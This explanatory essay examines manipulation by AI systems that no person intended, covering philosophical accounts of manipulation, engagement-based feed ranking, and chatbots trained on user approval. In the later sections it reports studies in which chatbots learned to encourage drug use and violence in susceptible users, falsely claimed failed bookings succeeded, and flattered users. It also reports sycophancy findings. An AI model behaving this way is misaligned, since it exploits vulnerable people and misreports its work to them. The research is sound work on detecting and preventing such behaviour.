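# Manipulation by AI Systems When No Person Intends It

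## What is manipulation, and why is intention usually part of it?

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually place between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and coercion, which uses threats or force. It works by making a person's beliefs, emotions or choices go wrong. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first recorded English use of the word in this sense to 1828, and philosophers began to publish papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. They wrote mostly about human manipulators. The standard example, which also opens *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), is Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will believe his wife unfaithful. Software now influences people too. Recommender systems choose and order what a user sees, as in a video feed, and conversational agents, today usually built on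 large language models, converse in ordinary language. Both can come to influence people through their weaknesses without anyone planning it as Iago did.

### The farewell case

In an invented example, a woman uses a companion app, a conversational agent sold as a friend, partner or confidant. One night she types that she is going to bed. The app replies that the hours without her are long and that it had hoped she would not leave it alone so soon. She feels guilty and stays for another twenty minutes. The company had trained the model behind the app by rewarding longer conversations, so replies that kept people talking became more frequent, including replies that play on guilt. No designer wanted users to feel guilty, wrote a guilt-inducing line or told the model to produce one. The company keeps logs of the conversations and can read them.

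A host who wants her friend to stay longer at dinner could persuade, coerce, deceive or manipulate him. She persuades him if she truthfully points out that the last train doesn't leave until midnight. She coerces him if she threatens to tell his employer about his debts unless he stays. She deceives him if she says the trains have stopped when she knows they are running. She manipulates him if she sighs that everybody always abandons her, so that he feels far guiltier than going home at ten warrants.

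Deception and manipulation overlap, though philosophers disagree about how much. The sigh, however, is an uncontroversial kind of example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle last revised in March 2026, opens with ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. Finding a definition that accounts for all ten is harder than it looks.

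### Attempts at a definition

Defining manipulation as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is far too broad on its own. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. People do these things to influence someone without offering reasons or making threats, yet it would be strange to accuse them of manipulation.

The most popular positive idea is that manipulation bypasses or subverts the reason of the person being influenced. Which tactics count then depends on how literally one takes "bypass". Conditioning would literally bypass reason, and so would subliminal advertising if it worked as legend has it. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) includes the story that students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. But hardly any everyday tactics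 work this way. The dinner guest does deliberate about whether to leave, and his guilt is one of the things he weighs, so on the literal reading the guilt trip isn't manipulation.

If any appeal to something other than reasons counts as bypassing instead, then the smile and the interview suit again count as manipulation, and so do the graphic warnings that health authorities use against smoking. One could plausibly reply that emotions can be rational too, since anger is a good response to injustice. But this leaves open which emotional appeals are manipulative, and that was more or less the original question.

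The view that manipulation "subverts" reason also has a counterexample, though it sounds better because it allows that the target thinks, but badly. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, recount the philosopher Moti Gorin's case of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but learns that her voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. The voters have reasoned well and reached a true conclusion, yet she still seems to have manipulated them.

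#### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Many people who write about technology have adopted this view, which is attractive because few users know why a feed shows them one video and not another. It also offers an explanation of why manipulation undermines reason, since people cannot scrutinise an influence they have not noticed.

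But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss. A person can see that her mother is trying to make her feel guilty, feel guilty anyway, and drive over for lunch. The woman with the companion app may likewise roll her eyes at the message while she answers it.

Defenders of the view can reclassify open guilt trips as coercion, although the host at dinner threatens nothing. Or they can say that the manipulator need only *try* to hide the influence, or hide her real purpose. This accounts for some cases, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Requiring an attempt at concealment also matters for software, because somebody has to make the attempt.

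#### Trickery and pressure

In his 1996 paper, Noggle instead defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that hardly bears on the choice. This "trickery" account fits Iago well, since he gives Othello false beliefs and baseless jealousy. It also fits the guilt trip, because the guilt is excessive.

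The trickery account does less well with nagging. The parent who finally buys the phone need not believe anything false or feel anything unsuitable; he has simply had enough. Supporters of the account also disagree about whose standard counts. Some say the influencer must regard the emotion as unsuitable, while others say it must actually be unsuitable. The difference seldom matters for a guilt trip between sisters, but it matters a good deal for the companion app. The first version cannot be applied to the app without identifying an influencer who has a view about whether the woman's guilt is suitable. The second requires only asking whether her guilt fits her situation, which can be judged without examining anyone else's mind.

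Pressure accounts cover cases that the trickery account misses. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it because refusing would be awkward and might sour the relationship. He is not convinced that the drug is best, but he could still resist the doctor, which he could not do if he were coerced. On this view, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. But Iago puts no pressure on Othello, and a conjuror's misdirection involves none either. Most of the philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

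Joel Rudinow roughly combined the two views in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition fits most of the everyday tactics listed, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

#### Two books of 2025

Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) offers a unifying answer, the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. The mistake can be a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle also gives a new explanation of manipulative pressure, arguing that it works because the target acts *akratically*, or against her own better judgement. A worn-down parent, for example, gives in even though he thinks he should refuse.

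The farewell case seems to fit this account in two ways. The woman's guilt is out of proportion to saying goodnight, and if she thinks she ought to be asleep, her next message also shows weakness of will. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account may depend on the claim that pressure always works through weakness of will. A parent whose daughter nags him for a phone might calmly decide that a quiet weekend is worth the price. He has made no mistake by his own standards, yet her nagging still looks like manipulation.

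Shlomo Cohen thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition of manipulation. In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) treats it as a cluster concept with ten criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a textbook case. They include getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, a lack of transparency, and making the target a pawn in a larger plan. One of the ten concerns the kind of intention behind the influence, and another concerns the intensity of that intention. Cohen connects the criteria through a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which the manipulator operates a person as one operates a machine.

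Counterexamples can't refute the cluster view in the usual way, because it sets no necessary conditions. The objection to it is that it gives up too much. Cohen accepts that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence, and he counts many harmless social gestures as manipulation, such as putting a nervous guest at ease by means that aren't strictly rational. People who use the word as an accusation will feel that this leaves something out. Jongepier and Klenk also observe that if manipulative acts share no common element, there cannot be one moral reason against all of them. Of the views discussed, the cluster view accommodates the companion app most easily. The app's replies meet several criteria and arguably fail the two about intention, which would make them a less typical case of manipulation without ruling them out.

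The disagreement remains unsettled. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies (2026) announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* for September 2026, with comments from four other authors to follow in March 2027.

### The intention requirement

Most of these accounts assume that something is manipulation only if the manipulator aims, consciously or not, to influence the target. This is the intention requirement. A minority of accounts drop it.

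The philosopher Marcia Baron uses an example to support the view that manipulation involves intention. Someone tells you she is terribly sorry for having manipulated you, but she didn't mean to and had no idea she was doing it. That apology would be normal if she had stepped on your foot, but for manipulation it sounds wrong, as though she didn't understand what she was confessing to.

Baron's 2014 chapter describes the *mens rea* of manipulation, borrowing the legal term for the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. On her account, the manipulator aims to get another person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. In a 2003 paper, Baron wrote that this recklessness shows either a failure to see other people as rational beings or an impatience with having to treat them as such. In other words, the manipulator has too little concern for the target as an agent, someone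 who makes her own decisions.

Manipulation requires both an intention to influence someone and an improper means of doing it. A host who wants her friend to stay, and is careful to give him only honest reasons, is persuading him. Suppose another woman complains on the phone about her lonely evenings, forgetting that her friend is in the next room. He overhears, feels guilty and stays. She may have been thoughtless, but she wasn't trying to get him to do anything, so it would be unfair to say that she manipulated him.

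This requirement is weaker than it may sound. The host can meet it without wanting her friend to suffer or thinking of herself as manipulating anyone. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a general requirement, that the manipulator be an agent who can form intentions, from a specific one, that her intention have a particular content. Noggle's 1996 account sets a specific requirement, that the manipulator be trying to lead the target's beliefs, desires or emotions astray. Baron requires less, and on her account the manipulator need not even be aware of her aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty. Joan does not consciously want this, yet the gifts seem manipulative.

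Young children are another reason to keep the intention requirement weak. They can be skilled manipulators long before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories describe.

If manipulation can involve unconscious aims, though, the odd apology proves less than it first seemed to. Joan could sincerely say that she didn't realise what she was doing, so the apology must sound odd because "I didn't mean to" suggests she had no aim at all, not even an unconscious one. The example is decent evidence that people expect *some* aim behind manipulation. But it relies on how a sentence sounds when one person says it to another, and it was not designed to test what people would say about software.

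One reason to think manipulation requires intention is that people blame manipulators, and they generally reserve blame for those who can act on intentions. Another is that intention often marks the difference between what somebody did to you and what merely happened to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that illustrates this, although it uses the example to argue a different point. On a subway car so crowded that everyone bumps into everyone, Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out through the closing doors. An accidental lurch could have made the rival just as late for his interview, but then nobody would have cheated him out of it.

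Jongepier and Klenk conclude that if manipulation requires intention and machines cannot have intentions, a machine can at most be the instrument of a human manipulator. A modern Iago might plant suggestive messages on Desdemona's social media account, using it as the original Iago used the handkerchief. If no person were behind the messages, they would not count as manipulation on this view, whatever Othello felt.

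### What makes manipulation wrong

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong on balance. Most would want an interrogator to play on a terrorist's vanity if that would reveal where a bomb is. The more common view is that manipulation is normally a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it. It is less clear what that respect is.

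Manipulation can be wrong because it harms people. Othello kills his wife, and the woman with the companion app loses sleep. But people can also manipulate someone for that person's own good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to return, but her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Irving has done her a great service, yet it would have been better if he had found another way. Anyone who agrees cannot believe that harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation. Similarly, the dispute over "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people toward better decisions, does not end when somebody shows that nudges help.

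Perhaps, then, manipulation is wrong because it weakens personal autonomy, a person's ability to make choices for her own reasons and in line with her own commitments. Tonya's case is awkward for this view too, because her commitment was to leave and Irving helped her keep it. A defender can answer that he weakened her autonomy that evening to protect it over the year. Sarah Buss raises the deeper objection that manipulated people still choose, and that an autonomous person would not even want a life free of manipulation, since courtship could hardly survive without it. The usual reply is that someone who chooses under false beliefs or under pressure is less able to reach her own ends, which is a kind of loss of autonomy even if the choice is still hers.

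A third answer, from the Kantian tradition, is that manipulation is disrespectful. Claudia Mills says the manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad one as readily as a good one. Massimo Renzo adds that the manipulator makes the target's own capacity to reason serve ends the target has not chosen. This applies to Irving, who imposes an end on Tonya, even though the end is kind. Cohen (2025) is unconvinced. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he argues that a good deal of politeness is manipulative, even though politeness is a way of showing respect. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives both the Kantian objection and one about welfare, that manipulation replaces the choice of the person who probably knows most about her own life with the choice of an outsider who knows less.

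Only some of these answers still apply when there is no manipulator. A target can be harmed or lose autonomy whatever the cause. But disrespect requires someone to do the disrespecting, so a rockfall can injure a hiker but can't treat her as a mere thing.

Ordinary talk of "responsibility" mixes several notions that are worth separating. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, whatever caused it. Wronging someone means violating a duty owed to that particular person, who then has grounds to complain. Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about an outcome. If someone slips on an icy doorstep, both the ice and the householder who left it there are causally responsible for the fall. Blameworthiness means deserving reproach for what one did, and it normally depends on what one knew, or should have known, and could control. Liability means having to answer for an outcome in law,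 often by paying for it. An employer can be liable for a driver's accident without being to blame.

In Iago's case, all of these trace back to one man. In the farewell case, the woman's side is nearly complete. She feels guilt that doesn't fit the situation, and it leads her to make a choice she would not otherwise have made. The replies that caused her guilt came from a model, and it is disputed whether that model can aim at anything. The case lacks a person who set out to influence her in particular and was willing to do so through guilt. The company comes closest, since it wanted longer conversations and may have cared too little about how the model would get them. But it wanted them from its users in general, and nobody there had this woman or her goodnight in mind.

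## How can a recommender system learn to exploit people without being told to?

A video feed can come to exploit a user through its selection of what she sees next, even though it cannot write messages urging her to stay. It exploits her when the company gains from one of her weaknesses in a way that does not serve her own aims. As with the companion app, this can happen even though everyone who built the feed asked only for more use of the product.

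### Ranking a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its main feed, and the description that X (2026) updated in May sets out the steps. When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and others from a search of the whole network for posts that match her history. It discards duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts by people she has blocked. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely she is to do each of fifteen things, such as liking the post, replying to it, sharing it, lingering on it, following its author or reporting it. The software combines these estimates into one score:

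score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

and so on through the list. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The software also lowers the scores of repeated authors so that nobody fills the feed. Then it sorts the posts and shows her the top ones. Whatever she does with them joins her history, and the next predictions draw on it.

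All fifteen predictions are about what the user will do, not whether a post will upset her or whether she will be glad tomorrow that she saw it. The negative actions capture some of this, since people block accounts that upset them. But if she writes a furious reply to a post that upset her, the system records only that she replied.

X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, leaving the neural network to learn from users' behaviour. People still make the most important choices, including what the network should optimise for. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

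People also choose the weights. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), explains that Twitter adjusted its weights so often that it stored them apart from the code. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a personal website about Twitter's earlier formula, a reply once had a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. At those weights, a post that one reader in ten will like earns 0.05 points from likes. A post that provokes one reader in a hundred to reply earns 0.135 points from replies, so it scores much higher even though far fewer people react to it.

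Finally, people override the scores. Narayanan found that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Overrides can also protect users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies have had to explicitly push angry posts and clickbait down their feeds, which suggests that the ranking had been pushing them up.

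### A worked example

Suppose a company chooses minutes watched as its target. One user values some of the videos the feed could show her, such as cookery lessons and her cousin's concerts, and she watches each of these for 4 minutes on average. Other videos upset her, such as clips of strangers screaming at each other in car parks. She would rather not see them, but she watches each for 6 minutes on average.

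At first the system has no data about her and shows both kinds equally often, so she watches for an average of 5 minutes per item. After a few days, her history links certain titles, sounds and uploaders with longer viewing. The model predicts about 6 minutes for the next car-park clip and 4 for the next cookery lesson, so the system places the clip higher in her feed. If it ranked items only by predicted minutes, the lessons would soon disappear. But suppose a variety rule reserves one item in ten for lessons. She now watches for an average of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 minutes per item.

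| Share of upsetting items in the feed | Average minutes per item | Share of her viewing time on items she values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 40% |
| 70% | 5.4 | 22% |
| 90% | 5.8 | 7% |
| 100% | 6.0 | 0% |

The feed has improved by 16% on the company's measure, but it has become much worse by her own standards, because only about 7% of her viewing time now goes to things she values, down from 40%.

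No variable in this calculation represents upset. The ranking needs only features that correlate with long viewing, so nobody had to define upset, measure it or ask for more of it. A large model may develop something like an internal variable for upset if that helps to predict what people do. Carroll and colleagues think the spread of angry content on social media is consistent with recommenders having learned to detect upset, though they also point to other causes, such as the supply of and demand for such posts.

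The company could correct the ranking by also predicting whether she would say that she wants more of an item. It would count yes as +1 and no as −1, multiply that by a weight *w*, measured in minutes, and add the result to the item's score. A cookery lesson would then score 4 + *w* and a car-park clip 6 − *w*, so any weight above one minute would put the lessons first. Leaving *w* at zero is also a choice, even if nobody at the company made it deliberately.

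The example assumes that upsetting items hold her attention longer. If they held it for only 3 minutes, the same procedure would clear them out of her feed. Ranking by engagement favours whatever holds a person's attention, whether or not it exploits a weakness, and for some people, some of the time, it will.

### The incentive to change the user

So far the feed has only adapted to the user. But what she watches may also change what she will watch later, and this gives the system another way to raise its score. Suppose the company offers a long drama series whose first five episodes hold her for 3 minutes each and whose later ones hold her for 10. A system that scores each item only by how long that item will hold her will never choose the series, because the first episode holds her for 3 minutes and a car-park clip holds her for 6. Over twenty items, however, the series holds her for 5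 × 3 + 15 × 10 = 165 minutes, while the clips hold her for 120. A system that maximises the total therefore does better by turning her into someone who follows the series.

A viewer may stay for the later episodes of a series because she has grown to love the characters. Or she may stay because she has already spent so much time on the series that stopping feels like a waste, a bias known as the sunk cost fallacy. Her viewing counts the same for the recommender in both cases. Carroll and colleagues use a series of the second kind as an example of how a recommender could exploit people.

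They say that a system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. To find such incentives, they use causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of what affects what. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for what its training rewards, and structure nodes for other relevant features of the world. In a diagram that they adapt from Evans and Kasirzadeh, the system chooses posts at each step, the user is in a certain state, and the system receives a reward. Simplified to two steps, the part that matters is this path:

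posts shown now → user's state later → reward later

If training counts the later reward, the system's decision can affect its reward by changing the user's state. Carroll and colleagues, following Everitt and others, call this an "instrumental control incentive". The incentive disappears if training counts only the immediate reward, because changing the user's later state then doesn't increase the reward. In the farewell case, the woman's readiness to feel guilty would be part of her state.

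A system can have an incentive to change its users without exploiting them. A program that orders mathematics exercises, for example, has an incentive to change what its students believe, and would be useless without one. A system may fail to act on its incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity to find the best strategy, or because it settles on a mediocre one. A system with little influence over its users also has little to gain from trying to change them.

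Companies can reduce the problem by rewarding a system only for the user's next reaction, but this may not eliminate it, because people repeatedly retrain and adjust these systems. Suppose engineers test ten versions of a ranker every month and keep the one that people use most. If one version happens to make its users less willing to stop watching and go to bed, it will tend to survive the test, even though its own formula scores only the next video. Carroll and colleagues warn that such a loop could favour manipulation over the long term even where no single round of training does.

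Designers can also weaken the incentive by penalising influence on users or limiting what the system can do. They can also train the system on a deliberately false causal model, in which its choices have no effect on parts of the user's state. But in 2023 Carroll and colleagues wrote that many large platforms seemed to be considering a move in the opposite direction, toward reinforcement learning on long-term measures. One of the original reasons was to reduce clickbait, since a system that plans further ahead gains less from a misleading headline. Such a system also has more opportunity to shape users' habits.

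### Evidence from real feeds

To show that a feed exploits people, researchers would need to show that its ranking favours certain items and that these items keep people's attention through a weakness rather than through interest. Outsiders can rarely run a platform's models, and platforms have little reason to publish embarrassing results, so researchers have used surveys and browser extensions instead.

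There is good evidence that feeds can change people in lasting ways. For an experiment that ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually spread, and effects of about 0.2 are conventionally considered small and 0.5 moderate.

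Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who had started with it, partly because the algorithmic feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. So posts do affect the user's later state. The experiment does not show that the algorithm had learned to change people in order to gain more use. Nor does it show that the algorithm exploited any weakness, since a user could simply be persuaded by an unfamiliar argument in the feed. The researchers also found no significant effect on well-being or on affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other political party.

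#### What users say they want

An audit of Twitter bears more directly on exploitation. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from.

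The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more animosity toward the other political side, by 0.24. They also made readers angrier, by 0.27, and slightly happier, by 0.12. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 higher overall, and they rated its political choices 0.18 lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

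The audit is the most direct evidence that ranking by engagement can move a feed away from what its users say they want. The chronological feed already reflects whom they chose to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the extra anger. But the audit covers only one platform at one moment, with ten tweets per feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. It also measures what the algorithm selected and doesn't show that the anger kept people reading.

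#### Re-ranking live feeds

Experiments that change people's feeds can test how such posts affect readers. In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that could re-order their feeds as they read. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use and seven of treatment. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and marked any post with at least four. The extension moved marked posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

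In a study published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys placed within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more. The effects on emotion had faded by the final survey.

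About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. This is striking evidence of unnoticed influence, which may especially worry people who define manipulation as hidden influence. But the researchers re-ordered the posts themselves, so this is little evidence of what X's system had learned. The treatments had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. These measures give little support to the assumption that upsetting items hold people longer, though Stray, Baker and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which toxic content did increase engagement.

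Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a larger and longer experiment of their own in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers, over six months around the 2024 American presidential election. One version favoured compassionate and reasoned posts and pushed down insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. These effects are small, though a platform could keep the new rankings in place indefinitely.

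People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, outsiders should not have been able to increase it while making the feed less divisive. The result is evidence against the idea that feeds are perfectly optimized to exploit people's weaknesses. It also suggests that a company could sometimes reduce divisive content without reducing use.

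However, users' reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being did not change detectably. The fall came mainly from the version of the feed that added news and from one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. People may enjoy a feed less even if it is better for society by the researchers' standards.

### Perhaps people simply like what they watch

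Someone might object that there is no weakness to exploit. Watching a video takes time, while answering a survey takes almost no effort, so what people do may be better evidence of what they want than what they say. Many people tell researchers they want serious documentaries, then spend the evening watching football highlights. On this view, a company that served them documentaries would be catering to how they like to see themselves rather than to what they want.

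Some evidence supports this. People in the Twitter audit rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall. Milli and colleagues also point out that many researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme political channels. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, which looks more like a deliberate choice.

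But people's use of a feed and their considered preference for it don't always rise together. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues found that the engagement-based feed was almost no better overall at giving users what they said they wanted, and was worse for political tweets. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) also found a gap, by interviewing participants about what they wanted to see. They preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference the remaining 23%. People who set up their own feeds by a structured manual method showed no reliable preference either way. It seems many people can say what they want from a feed but may need help to do it.

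A gap between behaviour and considered preference doesn't prove exploitation. Curiosity or a lack of better options can also lead people to watch things they wouldn't endorse. Considered preferences aren't always admirable, either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But animosity fell mostly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

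The case for calling a feed exploitative is much stronger when it keeps a person scrolling even though she thinks at the time that she should stop. That would be the weakness of will that Noggle thinks explains manipulative pressure. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted more tweets of a given kind, not whether they had wanted to stop.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and using the answers in the ranking. A company could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But it would have an obvious interest in not asking, or in ignoring users who say they want to spend half as much time there. And approval after the fact is weak evidence on its own, because a feed that has given someone a taste for videos of car-park fights may also have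 persuaded her that they are worth watching. That is a reason to ask her before the change as well.

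## How do chatbots come to exploit users' emotions, and how often do they?

Unlike a recommender system, a chatbot writes its own replies and can fit each one to what the user has told it. If a woman mentions her divorce, for example, the chatbot may bring it up again when she tries to leave. As with feeds, this kind of exploitation can result from what developers reward. They may reward companion apps for longer conversations, but for chatbots in general they often reward users' approval.

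### Training on approval

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. That text includes examples of people flattering each other, sulking and making each other feel guilty, so the model can produce similar language before anyone rewards it for doing so. Developers then adjust the model with feedback. They usually pay annotators to rate or compare its replies, and use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the preferred kinds of reply more frequent. They can also use feedback from users, such as clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

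User approval is often a decent stand-in for quality, since people tend to approve of replies that answer their questions, but it can also reward flattery. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to shout at his brother. He clicks thumbs-up if the chatbot says anyone would have lost his temper, but clicks nothing if it says he should apologise, even though he might have been grateful for that advice a month later. Over thousands of such conversations, training on this feedback moves the model toward telling people they were right, even if flattering replies get approval only slightly more often than frank ones.

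Who gives the feedback also affects what a model learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate it. Training on annotators' ratings can therefore teach it only the kinds of flattery that work on people in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so training on their feedback can teach the model to treat different people differently.

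In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot was praising nearly everything they typed, including some alarming plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. The update combined several changes, so the click-based reward probably contributed to the problem but has not been proven to have caused it.

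### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and his colleagues had published a more controlled demonstration a few months earlier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to favor the kinds of replies that had received a thumbs-up.

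The researchers generated 128,000 different opening situations across four kinds of conversation. Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Others asked for advice about a risky step they were unsure about, asked political questions, or wanted to book a trip through a tool that didn't work.

At first, harmful replies could win over all the simulated users. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, since users couldn't see the error. It also learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

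Not every real user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users approve of sound advice and only a minority approve of harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The susceptible users' profiles implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers found that the model learned to target them even when their profiles did not describe them as gullible.

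An example with invented numbers shows how a chatbot can win more approval by giving harmful encouragement only to the users who tend to approve of it. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve of sound advice 70% of the time and of harmful encouragement 30% of the time. The other two approve of sound advice 40% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
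|---|---|
| Gives sound advice to everyone | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 40% = 69.4% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 90% = 31.2% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4% |

Encouraging every user would badly hurt the company, so training works against it. Encouraging only the susceptible users, who are two in every hundred, earns the most approval. These users receive only harmful replies, but approval rises by just one percentage point, which an engineer watching the average would hardly notice.

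The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each adjustment improved results in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying to discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after the harmful training, and did not change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

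The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers decided how susceptible users would behave, and a language model playing a lonely or gullible person may not give a thumbs-up to the same replies as a real one. They concede that their set-up for the risky-advice conversations was unrealistic. The models were also small, though the same pattern appeared in larger ones from Google's Gemma 2 family. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval *can* produce manipulation aimed at the people most open to it, without anyone asking for this. Finding out how often commercial chatbots exploit people requires studying those chatbots directly.

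### Sycophancy in advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the largest study of sycophancy in personal advice, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

Researchers tested language models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts such as deception or forging a signature. The Reddit community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models endorsed the potentially harmful acts 47% of the time.

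The headline finding, that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the general requests and the Reddit posts. On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%, which is more than double the human rate. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by construction, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports the gaps in points, from 38 for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most.

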